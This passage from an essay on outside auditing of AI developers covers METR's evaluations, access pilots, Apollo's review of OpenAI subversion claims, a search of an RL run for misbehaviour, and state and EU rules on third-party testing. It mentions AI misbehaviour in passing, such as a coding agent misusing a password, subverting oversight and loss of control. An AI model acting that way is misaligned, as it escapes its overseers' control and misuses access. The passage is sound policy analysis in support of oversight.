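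Money is a smaller problem here than in financial auditing, where Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group accepts no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. But an unpaid auditor who needs to be invited back has some of the same incentives as a paid one. A developer that dislikes a review can decline the next, and it currently has few other forms of scrutiny to fear. A legal right of access would help more than a different source of funding.

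METR accepted a more restrictive version of the same arrangement for the Hugging Face inquiry, letting OpenAI set the dates and redact private information. In each case the outsiders decided that an incomplete public account was better than none. That seems right as long as readers know the terms, and other evaluators should publish theirs, as METR does.

### Pledges and legal duties

Most outside access is still voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and that they usually assessed models and rarely the safeguards or organisations around them. Assessments were also one-off, so a company could change a system afterwards without anyone outside rechecking it.

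A few companies have since given outsiders deeper access. The four-company pilot covered unreleased models, and METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo examine four claims about subversion and to let METR search its largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour. These arrangements go well beyond testing a public model because they give outsiders some of the records they need, according to the argument against substitution. They still depend on the company's continued agreement.

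Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. thezvi notes that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time. Anthropic disclosed its classifier gap in that report, and an outside reviewer could have examined it.

The law may eventually make some of this compulsory. Anthropic supported transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The Decoder reports that by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thought transparency was enough. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or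 withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can with an aircraft. Most of what he describes is testing models before release, which would not by itself show outsiders a company's monitoring or the agents it runs internally.

Existing rules also differ in what they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York measures only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, such as a coding agent misusing a password. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers it fully, and also asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

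The code does not define "appropriate". According to Charnock and colleagues, the code allows the term to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They suggest that these correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with matching amounts of information. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in ability would need more. This is their interpretation, not the regulator's. Until someone defines the term, one company could offer a few days of queries and another could open its training records, and both could say they had complied.

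None of these pledges or rules covers the company's own use of the coding agent. If the company wants an outside opinion, it will have to find an auditor itself and hand over the gateway logs, the permissions and the full system prompt. It should also agree beforehand that the auditor can publish a summary, or at least tell the board, if the company ends the audit early.
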